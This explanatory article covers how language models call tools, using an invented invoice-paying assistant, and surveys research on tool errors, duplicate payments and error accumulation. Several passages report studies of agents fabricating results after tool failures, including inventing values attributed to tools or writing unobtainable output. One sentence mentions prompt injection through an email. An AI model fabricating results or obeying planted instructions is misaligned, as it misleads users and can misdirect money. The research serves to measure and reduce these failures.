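# Language models that use tools: how chained systems fail and who is responsible for their errors

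## How a language model is connected to tools

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. By itself it can describe a bank transfer but cannot make one. To let it act, engineers connect it to ordinary software that scans its output for requests in an agreed format and carries them out, for example by querying a database, sending an email, moving money or running a command on a computer. The functions a model can request this way are called its tools. Companies now use models with tools to write software, search records and handle office work that people used to do.

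A language model with tools can fail in ways that a model without them cannot, because its text has effects in the world and those effects are reported back to it as more text. When such a system pays the wrong company, several pieces of software and several organisations have been involved in carrying out the original request. Working out what went wrong and who is responsible starts with understanding how these parts are connected.

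### The tool-call loop

A tool call is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. The model writes the request, and the software around the model, called the harness, carries it out. *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The harness also builds the model's input and decides when a run ends. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes the whole system as a language model plus a harness.

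The text that a model receives at one step is its context. A run goes round the following loop:

1. The harness sends the model a context that holds the user's request, any standing instructions and a description of each available tool.
2. The model replies with ordinary text, or with one or more tool calls.
3. The harness reads the function name and the arguments out of each call and runs the function.
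4. The harness adds the call and its result to the context and sends the enlarged context back to the model.
5. The loop repeats from step 2 until the model replies without a tool call or the run hits some limit.

The model receives a tool's description and, later, its result but, as Anthropic points out, never the code behind the tool. If the description is misleading or the result is wrong, the model has no other information about the tool to check it against. A reply without a tool call ends the loop, but the task may be unfinished, because the reply could be a refusal or text cut off by a length limit.

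Consider an invented example. A small furniture maker uses an assistant to pay the invoices that its suppliers send by email. The assistant has four tools: `read_email`, `look_up_supplier`, which searches the firm's register of suppliers, `pay`, and `send_confirmation`. In the format that OpenAI's *Function calling* documents for developers, the description of the payment tool might look like this:

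```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "pay",
  "description": "Pays a supplier from the firm's main account. Call look_up_supplier first.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "account": {"type": "string", "description": "Account number from the supplier register"},
      "amount": {"type": "number", "description": "Amount in euros"},
      "reference": {"type": "string", "description": "Invoice number"}
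    },
    "required": ["account", "amount", "reference"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "strict": true
}
```

And this is a call that the model might write in reply:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_3",
  "name": "pay",
  "arguments": "{\"account\":\"0042-7719\",\"amount\":1840,\"reference\":\"4471\"}"
}
```

Part of the description is a schema, which formally specifies the arguments the function takes and their types. Software can enforce the schema, which guarantees that `amount` is a number but not that it matches the invoice. The rest of the description is plain English, and it works only as far as the model follows it. For example, it may include an instruction to look up the supplier first, but nothing in the schema prevents the model from making a payment without doing so.

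Tool descriptions also take up space in the context. OpenAI's system puts them in the standing instructions at the start, where they count against the model's length limit and the developer pays for them as input. As a loose guideline, OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, and it provides a search tool that lets newer models load others when needed. It also advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that their code already has. By that standard, the `pay` tool above is poorly designed, because the model has to copy an account number from one tool's result into another tool's arguments when the harness could have fetched the number directly from the register.

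### One successful run

On Monday a clerk at the furniture maker types, "Pay the invoice from Marlow Timber." The harness sends this request to the model along with the four descriptions. The model replies with a call to `read_email`, and the harness fetches the email and adds its text to the context. The email is about invoice 4471, which is for €1,840 and due on Friday.

The model then calls `look_up_supplier` with the name Marlow Timber, and the register returns account 0042-7719. With the amount from the email and the account from the register in its context, the model writes the call to `pay` shown above. The harness passes the call to the bank, which returns the status "accepted" and a payment number. The model then calls `send_confirmation` with a short message to the supplier, and the email system reports that the message has been sent. The model has no more calls to make, so it writes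 to the clerk that invoice 4471 is paid.

The four tool calls required five replies from the model, each based on a longer context than the one before. The recorded sequence of outputs, calls and results is called the run's trace, and the clerk saw only its last sentence.

### Pipelines and agents

The furniture maker could have given the same model less freedom. In the simplest setup, the clerk would paste an invoice into a single model call, ask for its supplier, amount and number, and decide what to do with the answer. A pipeline runs several model calls and tools in an order that a programmer fixed beforehand, using the output of one as the input of another. Here the code would fetch the email, have the model extract the details, look up the supplier, pay, and have the model draft a confirmation. In an agent, the model chooses each tool call in turn until it stops or is stopped. The invoice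 assistant is an agent, even though on Monday it took the same steps the pipeline would have taken.

Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic make the same distinction. They call the fixed arrangement a "workflow" and reserve "agent" for systems in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage", in passages that Willison quotes with approval in *Building effective agents*. Other people define "agent" differently. Van Duijn and colleagues, for instance, emphasize feedback, meaning that an agent acts, observes the effect and adapts. Willison complains that people often assume everybody shares their definition.

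Whether code or the model chooses the next step affects how the system can fail, because a fixed order is a safeguard. A pipeline that looks up the supplier before every payment cannot skip the lookup, but an agent can, whatever its instructions. If an invoice carries the name of Marlow Timber's parent company, the pipeline finds no such supplier and halts. An agent may search older emails, work out the connection and pay correctly, but it may also infer a connection that does not exist.

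A newer arrangement sits between the two, with the model in effect writing a pipeline for each task. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes how a model can write a short program that calls several tools, with loops and conditions, and passes only a condensed result back to the context. This saves room in the context, but the model does not read the intermediate results unless the program passes them on. OpenAI recommends the method for work such as filtering and comparing data. For actions that change records or need approval, which include payments, it advises direct calls by default, so that the point of authorisation stays clear.

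### From research prototypes to a common protocol

Research on connecting language models to tools preceded the commercial products. In 2022 researchers at AI21 Labs described MRKL, a design in which a router sends each question to a suitable module, such as a language model or a calculator program. Later that year, researchers at Princeton and Google published ReAct, in which the model writes some reasoning and then an action, reads the result, and repeats the cycle. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) describes ReAct as one of the methods that laid the groundwork for today's agents. For Toolformer, published in early 2023, Meta researchers instead trained a model to insert tool calls into its own text. In June 2023 OpenAI added function calling to its API, so developers no longer had to extract a model's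 requests from free-form text.

Each integrator still had to write its own link to each bank, calendar or database. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, replaces these links with one message format. A tool provider runs a server that publishes a list of tools with their descriptions. A client inside the harness fetches the list, puts the descriptions in the model's context and forwards the model's calls to the server. Willison (2026), in *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)*, describes a very small server with three tools, which list databases, show a database's structure and run a query. Willison connected Claude to a copy of his blog's database and asked what he had written lately about MCP. Claude ran seven queries to find out, in a sequence that nobody had planned in advance.

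In December 2025 Anthropic handed MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation that it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. MCP had more than 10,000 active public servers at the time, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). The protocol's software libraries had more than 700 million downloads in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from about 90 million a month a year earlier, according to *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026). Automated systems download the same library repeatedly, so the figure is a better guide to activity than to the number of users.

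The current version of MCP is named after its release date, 2026-07-28. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next version. The main change in July was that the protocol became stateless. Under earlier versions, a client opened a session and the server kept track of it, whereas now every request carries all the information the server needs. *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) explains that a server that has to remember something between calls can issue an identifier, which the model then passes back as an argument. It reports that this works better than hidden session data, because the model can see the identifier and carry it from tool to tool. However, the model must also copy the identifier correctly. A server can now answer a call with a request for further input, such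 as a confirmation from the user, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. A bank could use this to hold a payment until the clerk approves it.

Models can also use tools without MCP. On Anthropic's platform, the great majority of tool traffic goes to functions that developers define and run themselves. Many harnesses also give the model a command line, from which it can reach almost any service on the internet. Willison says this more flexible method eclipsed MCP for a while after MCP's boom in 2025. He has since warmed to MCP again, partly because a command line with internet access is risky and partly because separate, named tools are easier to audit and control. The furniture maker would have to choose between an agent limited to four actions and one that can do nearly anything its login permits.

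### The parties behind the assistant

Several parties are involved in Monday's payment. The model developer trained the language model and sells access to it. The integrator, a software firm, built the harness and wrote the tool descriptions. The bank and the email host are tool providers because they run services that the agent calls. The furniture maker is the deployer because it uses the system for its own purposes and gives the system access to its money. The clerk is the user. Marlow Timber is an affected outsider. It had no say in the system and may not know that software handles its invoices, but it goes unpaid if the run goes wrong.

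One company can hold several of these roles. A deployer with its own programmers may also be the integrator. Anthropic trains Claude and also runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers. A single request can trigger several rounds of calls to these tools before the integrator's software receives a reply.

The user may also be absent. MCP's authorisation rules are written for a person who approves access in a browser, but Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) observe in *The New MCP Roadmap* that more and more callers are agents that run in the cloud for an absent user or delegate narrower powers to other agents. If the furniture maker schedules its assistant for two in the morning, the bank receives valid credentials when no clerk is there to answer questions.

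### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers who study the reliability of computer systems distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault causes an error, which is an incorrect state in the system. A failure occurs when, as a result, the system does not do what it was meant to do.

Suppose Marlow Timber changed banks in the spring and nobody updated the register. The outdated entry is a fault, and it may sit for months without harm. When the assistant looks up the supplier, the old account number enters the context, and the run is now in error. If the assistant pays into that account and the supplier does not get its money, that is a failure. The chain from fault to failure can stop earlier if the bank finds that the account is closed and rejects the payment. The labels also depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. The outdated entry is already a failure for whoever maintains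 the register, but an external fault for the assistant. Babu and Agrawal find many problems of this kind at the boundary between the model and its surroundings, where even a capable model may face a tool that times out, an argument that does not fit the schema or a stale record.

When a model has tools, its errors can take effect before anyone reads them. If a model without tools writes the wrong account number, a person will probably see it before any money moves. But a call to `pay` with that number instructs a bank to send the money. The furniture maker cannot undo the payment by correcting the text and has to ask the bank, or the stranger who received the money, to send it back.

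The other, less visible change is that each result that enters the context becomes a premise for the next step, and nothing in the basic loop checks it. The model wrote its call to `pay` based on an email and a register entry that no one had verified that morning. A dishonest sender could have planted instructions in the email that the model would follow as if they came from the clerk, an attack known as prompt injection. Integrators can add checks between the steps, but each check covers only the problems its designer foresaw.

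If the register entry is outdated and the old account is still open, every step appears to succeed, just as in the successful run. The bank accepts the payment, the confirmation goes out, and the model reports to the clerk that invoice 4471 is paid. This is a silent failure, a failure that the system reports as success. No tool returns an error message, and the first person who could notice the mistake is whoever reads Marlow Timber's bank statement.

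## Errors in a single tool call

A tool call can go wrong because the model misuses a working tool, or because the tool breaks down and the model continues as if it had worked. Researchers have measured both kinds of error, mostly with tools whose correct results they already knew.

### Errors when the tool works

Suppose Marlow Timber sends the furniture maker another invoice, number 4502, for €4,800. The assistant misses a needed call if it takes the account number from the email and pays without looking up the supplier. If the clerk writes "confirm Marlow's account number" and the assistant sends Marlow a confirmation email, it has chosen the wrong tool. If it asks the bank to pay €48,000, it has chosen the right tool but given it a wrong argument. The model can also mishandle a correct result. If the bank returns "awaiting approval" and the model tells the clerk that the invoice is paid,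 it has ignored the result, and if it adds that the money will arrive on Thursday, it has invented one. The assistant makes a needless call if the clerk asks what "net 30" means and it searches the register for a supplier called "net 30". Every call in these examples fits its tool's schema, so the harness would carry it out.

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) measured most of these errors in 19 models. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks from finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. The model needs a tool to answer 750 of them and should answer the other 250 from general knowledge. The tools are simulated, and in the 750 tool tasks they return values that differ from what a model has probably memorised. For example, a stock-price tool might return $247.83 where the training data suggest about $180, so a model that answers $180 has evidently not used the result. A set of fixed rules and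 two language models labelled each answer by majority vote.

The best model, xAI's Grok-4.3, called the right tool and reported its result faithfully in 86% of the tool tasks. For every model but one, the most common error was failing to make a needed call, at rates of 12% to 29%. Models ignored a tool's result less often, at rates below 6% for all but two models, and no model invented data in more than 3% of tasks.

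The two exceptions were Meta's Llama 3.1 models. The smaller one ignored the tool's result in 30% of the tool tasks and called a tool in 98% of the tasks that needed none. The larger one, with 70 billion parameters, made needless calls in 78% of those tasks. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, about the same size, made none. Soni concludes that whether a model avoids needless calls depends more on its family and training than on its size.

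Two other models, which Soni left out of the ranking, made no valid calls in the tool tasks. Some of their answers still began with "Per" and the name of a tool, followed by plausible values. A clerk who saw only such an answer would think the assistant had looked the values up.

Models ignored tool results most often in finance, although the instructions for those tasks emphatically told them to treat a tool's result as the truth even if it contradicted what they remembered. By the fixed rules alone, and excluding the two Llama models, the median rate was 12% in finance and less than 1% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that models are more inclined to rely on memory over the tool's answer for familiar quantities such as share prices.

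Each ToolFailBench task is a single exchange with nine tools available, so it reveals little about how models choose tools or write arguments in longer work. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with 1,000 tasks on 36 real MCP servers. On average, a model had to find the four tools it needed among 15. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* describes how tools that are reasonable on their own can lengthen a run, or make recovery from errors more fragile, when a model has them all at once.

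Bandi and colleagues diagnosed roughly 6,900 failures across 20 models, and choosing the wrong tool accounted for only 9% of them. Badly formed arguments accounted for 7%, making no call for about 10%, and failing to recover from a tool's error for another 10%. The remaining 63% lay outside the calls. Models misunderstood the task, stopped before they had all the evidence, or combined correct results wrongly. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic in the test, rarely stopped early, but combining results wrongly accounted for 20% and 25% of their failures, respectively. An automatic process assigned one main cause to each failure, so the boundaries between these categories are rough.

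*Diagnosing Failure Modes in MCP Tool-Using Agents* tests more directly how much the choice of tool matters. It follows five agents through 427 MCP-Atlas tasks and assigns each failed run to one of six stages:

- making no call
- choosing the tool
- continuing the sequence of calls
- writing the request
- using the evidence
- keeping the software running

In one experiment, giving agents only the correct tools for each task improved their success only modestly, and many runs still failed at the later stages. Agents that used the same relevant tools got different outcomes, depending on how precise their queries were, whether they connected one result to the next and whether they kept going. Guidance in advance helped more than feedback after the agent had answered, although many failures then moved to a later stage.

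OpenAI's suggestion to offer fewer than 20 functions at a time therefore addresses a real but minor source of errors. The furniture maker's assistant has only four tools, so it would gain more from not having to copy account numbers.

### When the tool fails

ToolFailBench rewards a model for relying on what its tools return, which is a good policy only while the tools work. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested how agents respond to faulty tools. Their test environment, RetryRealistic, gives an agent eight tools that work on real files, real databases and a local web server. Each of its 30 tasks requires two to seven calls and has a second route to the right answer. In each test run, the researchers introduced one of nine faults into a chosen call. A retry succeeded half the time after a timeout, a network error or a locked database, and never after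 the other six faults.

Agents built on four models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5) went through 2,100 of these faulted runs. Claude Opus 5.5 compared each final answer with the known correct one. It graded an answer as fabricated if the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported value, regardless of intent, and as an honest failure if the agent reported the data as unavailable or stated no result.

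Depending on the model, the agents reached the right answer in 19% to 68% of runs and gave a confident fabrication in 6% to 26%. DeepSeek-V4 did best on both measures. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right almost as often (63%) but fabricated more than three times as often (19%). An agent's success rate is therefore a poor guide to what it does when it fails.

The kind of fault mattered more than the model, although each explained only a small part of the variation in fabrication (6% and 4%). The results for all four models together were:

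| Fault | Can a retry succeed? | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | No | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed data | No | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | No | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | Yes | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | Yes | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | No | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Command ends with an error | No | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
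| Not found | No | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | Yes | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

When agents lacked permission to open a file, they seldom found the answer but usually admitted that they hadn't. They failed partly because the rules prevented them from changing the file's permissions. When the researchers allowed such changes, DeepSeek-V4 recovered in 82% of these runs, up from 10%, while Llama-3.1-8B still almost never did. A firm may still prefer an agent that reports the problem to one that changes the permissions itself.

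When a tool returned partial but plausible data without a warning, the agents often treated it as complete. In one example, a read returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the correct figure was $48,750.

### Silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues use the term "silent ingestion" for cases where an agent accepts faulty data as valid the first time it receives it, without retrying or mentioning a problem, and bases its answer on it. In 91% of runs where a tool returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once.

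The same thing could happen at the furniture maker. Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to pay everything the firm owes Marlow Timber, and the email system returns only three of the five invoices. The assistant pays those three and reports that the account is settled. Its arithmetic is right and the trace shows no failed calls, so the report looks the same as if there had been only three invoices.

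The best evidence for this explanation comes from an experiment that interfered with the same call at the same point and varied only what the agent received. Agents fabricated in 35% of runs when they got misleading partial data, in 20% when they got a valid but empty result, and in 16% when they got a message that the data were unavailable. For Llama-3.1-8B, however, the rates for partial data and for the message were close (37% and 33%).

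The researchers also point to how often agents retried. After a fault that no retry could fix, agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7% of runs, while those that repeated it at most once fabricated in 21%. This difference may come from the kind of fault and have little to do with retrying. A call that returns partial data does not visibly fail, so the group with few retries includes all the runs with partial data. The comparison therefore may not show that agents become honest once they notice trouble.

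The agents fabricated less when they reasoned in writing. Without written reasoning, they found the right answer as often, but fabrication rose from 17% to 26%. An added instruction never to fabricate lowered the rate to 14%, mostly for faults that produced an explicit error. It did not help with partial data (38% without the instruction, 40% with it), presumably because an agent that mistakes half a table for the whole does not identify its answer as fabricated.

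If agents fabricate because they fail to notice a fault, a clear signal from the tool should help. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) sent Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash hundreds of unusable results from simulated company systems. Under instructions like those a company might use, the model never misled the user when the result carried the status "error". When the status was "ok" but a placeholder had replaced the value, the model gave a false value or a false excuse in 45% of its answers. Sometimes it repeated the placeholder as if it were the answer.

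Truncated results did the least damage of any silent fault in this experiment, at 3.5%, whereas partial data did the most damage in RetryRealistic. This is probably because Sethi and colleagues cut the result off before the requested value, which left an obvious gap, while the agent in RetryRealistic could still add up the remaining rows.

Silent failures of this kind also happen by accident. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of 15 scientific tools, traces most of the confirmed cases to gaps in the databases' interfaces or in the wrapper code that connects them to agents. The audit gives examples of the problem but does not estimate how common it is.

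### Checking what came back

Kaynar and colleagues tried to catch fabrications with a monitor that combines a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with ordinary code. Once an error appears in a run, the model reviews each later step and can send the agent a correction. Before the agent delivers its final answer, the code checks whether the main figures appear in any tool result, and it recomputes sums, averages and counts from the rows the agent received. A language model then checks only whether the answer addresses the original question. If a check fails, the agent may revise its answer once. An early version that just had a model judge whether the answer was fabricated rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones.

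With the monitor, correct answers rose from 46% to 56% of runs and fabrication fell from 17% to 11%. However, supervising the steps took about six extra model calls per run, and for Claude Haiku 4.5, correct answers fell by about six percentage points while fabrication fell by seven.

The monitor helped least with partial data, where fabrication was most common, lowering the rate only from 38% to 32%. It never acted in 224 of those 324 runs because it activates after an error, and none had appeared. Recomputing a total does not help either when the total matches the incomplete rows. To catch the mistake, a monitor would need outside information, such as the number of rows the table should contain. For the furniture maker's payments, that could be Marlow Timber's statement of what the firm owes.

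Sethi and colleagues achieved a larger reduction with a simpler measure. They told the model to write a status line before its answer, marking the retrieval as OK or FAILED. Misleading answers fell from 14% to under 1%. None of the nine agent frameworks they audited tells a model what to do when a tool fails. Ordinary code can read the status line, so a harness could use it to stop a payment. But every result in their test was unusable, so the test cannot show how often the line would make a model reject good data. Each question also asked for a single value, so the test doesn't show whether the line would flag a total computed from half a table.

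Researchers caused the faults deliberately in both experiments, so the percentages describe how agents behave after a tool fails, not how often tools fail in practice. None of the four models in RetryRealistic was among the strongest of late 2026, and the two Llama models dated from 2024. Newer models may do better, although even DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 27% of its runs with partial data. The figures for partial data may also be too low, because in 84 of the 307 runs with that fault, the result contained nothing to degrade and the fault had no effect.

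### Actions that succeed but report an error

A tool call can also return an error after the tool has carried it out. The assistant instructs the bank to pay Marlow Timber €4,800 for invoice 4502. The bank makes the payment, but its reply gets lost. After 30 seconds the harness stops waiting and adds "Error: request timed out" to the context. The model treats the timeout as a failed payment and repeats the call. The bank processes it as a new request and sends another €4,800. This time the reply arrives, and the assistant correctly tells the clerk that invoice 4502 is paid, but the firm has now paid €9,600 instead of €4,800.

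A timeout shows only that no answer came in time. The bank may never have received the request or may already have carried it out, and the harness records the same error in both cases.

Programmers dealt with this problem long before language models could call tools. The sender attaches a label, called an idempotency key, to the request and uses the same key for every retry. A bank that supports such keys records the ones it has already handled, so when the second request for €4,800 arrives with the same key, the bank does not pay again.

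The method fails if the retry carries a different key, which can happen when the model rewrites its request. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) compute the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the content of the request and the period in which it was made. If the harness resends the original request with its original key, the bank can recognise it. But if the harness passes the error back to the model, the model writes a new call. Suppose the model wrote the reference as "4502" the first time and "Invoice 4502" the second. A key computed from the new text will be different, and the bank will pay twice. A new call in a later period would have the same effect.

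Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues did not test rewritten requests, but this consequence follows from their formula. Their software avoids most of the danger by handling uncertain outcomes itself instead of returning them to the model. The furniture maker's integrator could go further and have the harness issue one key for each approved invoice, however the model words the call.

When a tool does not support idempotency keys, software can check whether the action has already taken effect before it tries again. For the payment, it would look for a transfer with the reference 4502 and resend the request only if there was none. The check can be inconclusive because some systems take time to show a change. The invoice assistant cannot currently make this check because none of its four tools lists past payments.

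In an experiment with simulated tools, Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues compared immediate retries with a wrapper that checks first and also uses idempotency keys. One task was to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. Google's Gemini Flash-Lite performed each task 25 times with each method at three fault levels, for a total of 300 runs. The share of runs with a duplicated action was:

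| Task | Fault level | Immediate retry | Check before retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | Low | 20% | 0% |
| Activate customer | Medium | 44% | 16% |
| Activate customer | High | 72% | 20% |
| Record invoice | Low | 32% | 0% |
| Record invoice | Medium | 52% | 16% |
| Record invoice | High | 76% | 20% |

In the invoice task, the agent that retried immediately still ended with the correct record in at least 96% of runs. A test that checked only the final record would have missed nearly all the duplicates.

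The experiment is small, and two of the six reductions (those for customer activation at the low and medium fault levels) narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The comparison also favours the wrapper, because the other agent was instructed to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. A sensibly built harness might already do better than that agent.

A separate test on the customer task was meant to show which part of the wrapper helped. Agents that retried immediately succeeded in about 58% of runs and duplicated an action in 42%. Agents that checked first and retried only if necessary succeeded in 72% and duplicated an action in 28%. Agents that checked but never retried succeeded in 80% and duplicated an action in 20%. The differences between the two checking methods are too small to settle whether retrying after a check is worthwhile. For a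 payment, though, a second transfer usually does more harm than a delay, so the assistant has good reason to stop and ask the clerk whenever the check leaves any doubt.

### How the error message reaches the model

How a model responds to an error also depends on where the error appears in its context. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) gave 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters the same error texts but varied how the software delivered them. Some errors were temporary, so the model should retry. Others named a wrong argument, which the model should correct, or reported a refusal, after which it should stop and tell the user.

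A model normally receives an error inside the tool's result. In the first experiment, when errors arrived this way, five of the six models retried after a temporary fault in at most 37% of cases. When the software instead removed the failed call from the context and described the error in a note attached to the user's request, the same five models nearly always responded correctly to temporary faults and wrong arguments.

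Llama-3.1-8B kept calling tools after a refusal that no retry could overcome. Adding the sentence "Do not call any tool again" did not stop it in any of 60 cases, but a new user message after the failed call stopped it in 59 of 60. In a later experiment, the larger Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95% of refusals when the context was unchanged. It stopped after 2% when the software removed the failed call and attached a note to the earlier request. When the software kept the failed call and put the note in a new message, the model stopped after 100%.

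Woo and colleagues then built this last arrangement into the software that runs the model. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tasks with faulty tools, it raised success after explicit errors by 14 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by about 10 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. On Loud/Quiet, which scores the final state after a longer conversation, it made no measurable difference. Some models did worse with it on some tasks.

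In a small test, a coding agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access. With the new arrangement, the agent reported the refusal in all 12 runs. Without it, the agent reported the refusal in 7 of 12 runs, and in the other 5 it wrote a file of results that it could not have obtained.

The software had to classify each error by its wording, and it gave the right guidance for only 30% of the explicit errors in ToolMaze. An alternative program that was given the type of each error did better by a further 17 to 19 points, even though it left its guidance inside the tool's result. This suggests that tools should report the type of error and whether a retry is safe.

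Better delivery of guidance can also make a model repeat an action it should not. In these experiments, the guidance for temporary faults is that a retry can be expected to succeed. After the payment to Marlow Timber timed out, that advice would make a second transfer of €4,800 more likely. Woo and colleagues recommend limiting it to calls that only read data or are protected against duplicates. For `pay`, the harness should report the outcome as unknown and hold any further payment of invoice 4502 until someone has checked the bank's records.

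## How errors accumulate over many steps

At the end of the month, the clerk asks the assistant to pay the invoices that have come in, about a dozen of them. Each takes four tool calls, so the run takes roughly 50 steps. If the assistant makes an error in 2% of its steps, it will complete all 50 without an error only 36% of the time.

If an assistant has a 2% chance of making an error at each step, its chance of completing 50 steps without one is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. In general, with an error rate of e per step and n steps, the chance of a run without errors is (1 − e)ⁿ. If the assistant catches and repairs 80% of its errors before they do any harm, only 0.4% of steps leave a lasting error, and the chance of success rises to 0.996⁵⁰, or about 82%. Halving the error rate without any repairs would raise the chance of success only to about 60%.

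In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve the same formula for the number of steps. At an error rate of 1% per step, a model can take 69 steps before its chance of having made no errors falls to one half. At 0.5%, it can take 138. This improvement would barely show in a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of the tasks the model can complete without error half the time.

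The formula assumes that every step is equally risky, that errors are independent of each other, and that any unrepaired error ruins the run. None of these assumptions is quite true, and some departures from them make the formula overestimate how often runs fail, while others make it underestimate.

### Whether risk stays constant

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks and estimates each model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that METR's results on 170 tasks roughly fit a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a person. If the risk is constant, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour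 task.

If the risk is constant, the 50% horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its 50% horizon, and 99% of the time on tasks a seventieth as long. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time. That implies horizons of 19 minutes at 80% and less than a minute at 99%. METR measured 15 minutes at 80%.

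Ord withdrew the constant-risk hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a curve that lets the risk of failure change over time, and for every model the risk seemed to fall as the task went on. This would mean agents do better on very long tasks, but worse on short ones, than they would if the risk were constant.

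However, METR's data compare tasks that differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the furniture maker's batches of invoices are easy, with a 1% risk of error per step, and half are hard, with a 10% risk. Overall, the assistant completes 63% of ten-step batches and 47% of 20-step batches without an error. If every step in every batch carried the same risk, the figure for 20 steps would be 39% (63% squared). The risk therefore seems to fall, although it never changes within a batch. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the same curve can come from tasks whose risk is constant, falling or rising.

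In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) reviewed 27 papers and grouped agents' failures into six clusters, from badly formed tool calls to flaws in the benchmarks themselves. They reached the opposite conclusion from Ord, arguing that agents seldom notice and undo an early error, so the chance of a clean run falls faster than it would under a constant risk. Part of their evidence is METR's finding that models nearly always succeeded on tasks under four minutes but less than 10% of the time on tasks over four hours. This finding does not support their claim, because a constant risk with a half-life of 59 minutes gives success rates of about 95% at four minutes and 6% at four hours. The review has better evidence from a study of web agents, whose success rate fell from 40–50% to below 10% when researchers placed the same task inside a longer history. The agents mostly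 lost track of the original goal or got stuck in loops.

Zhao measured the effect of length more directly, by giving models the same steps in tasks of different lengths. The model started from a number and applied a series of multiplications and additions from two lists. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when those were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. In the longer runs, the model was also much more likely to make an error in the second 24 steps than in the first 24. In a later experiment, the longer lists in the prompt accounted for most of the effect on this model, and the request for more answers accounted for little of it. For a second model, gpt-oss-20b, accuracy on the first 48 steps fell by 32 percentage points when the task had 96 steps, and the longer lists explained about half of the drop.

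Both models are small and neither used tools, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the invoice assistant. But the same step can become riskier when the context contains more material. The integrator could guard against this by having the harness start a fresh run for each invoice.

### Errors that lead to further errors

When the assistant picks the wrong supplier from the register, the payment that follows is wrong too, even if the model copies the account number perfectly. Sinha and colleagues found a less obvious connection between errors. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the addition was right, even if the previous total was wrong.

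Sinha and colleagues then replaced some of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Length alone also reduced accuracy somewhat. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after 100 turns if the history was free of errors, but even they got worse when it contained errors. They suggest this happens because models learn to produce a likely continuation of their context, so a history of mistakes makes further mistakes more likely.

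Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Only Qwen3 models that had learned to reason in writing through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at its task, did not show it. These models stayed about as accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training may have made them less likely to continue a pattern, or they may not have used their earlier answers, which their reasoning never mentioned. For models without such training, removing the earlier answers from the context helped, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem. The strongest models now usually have this training, so the effect is probably weaker in current agents than in most of the models Sinha and colleagues tested. An outdated account number in the context would still mislead a reasoning model, because nothing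 marks it as an error.

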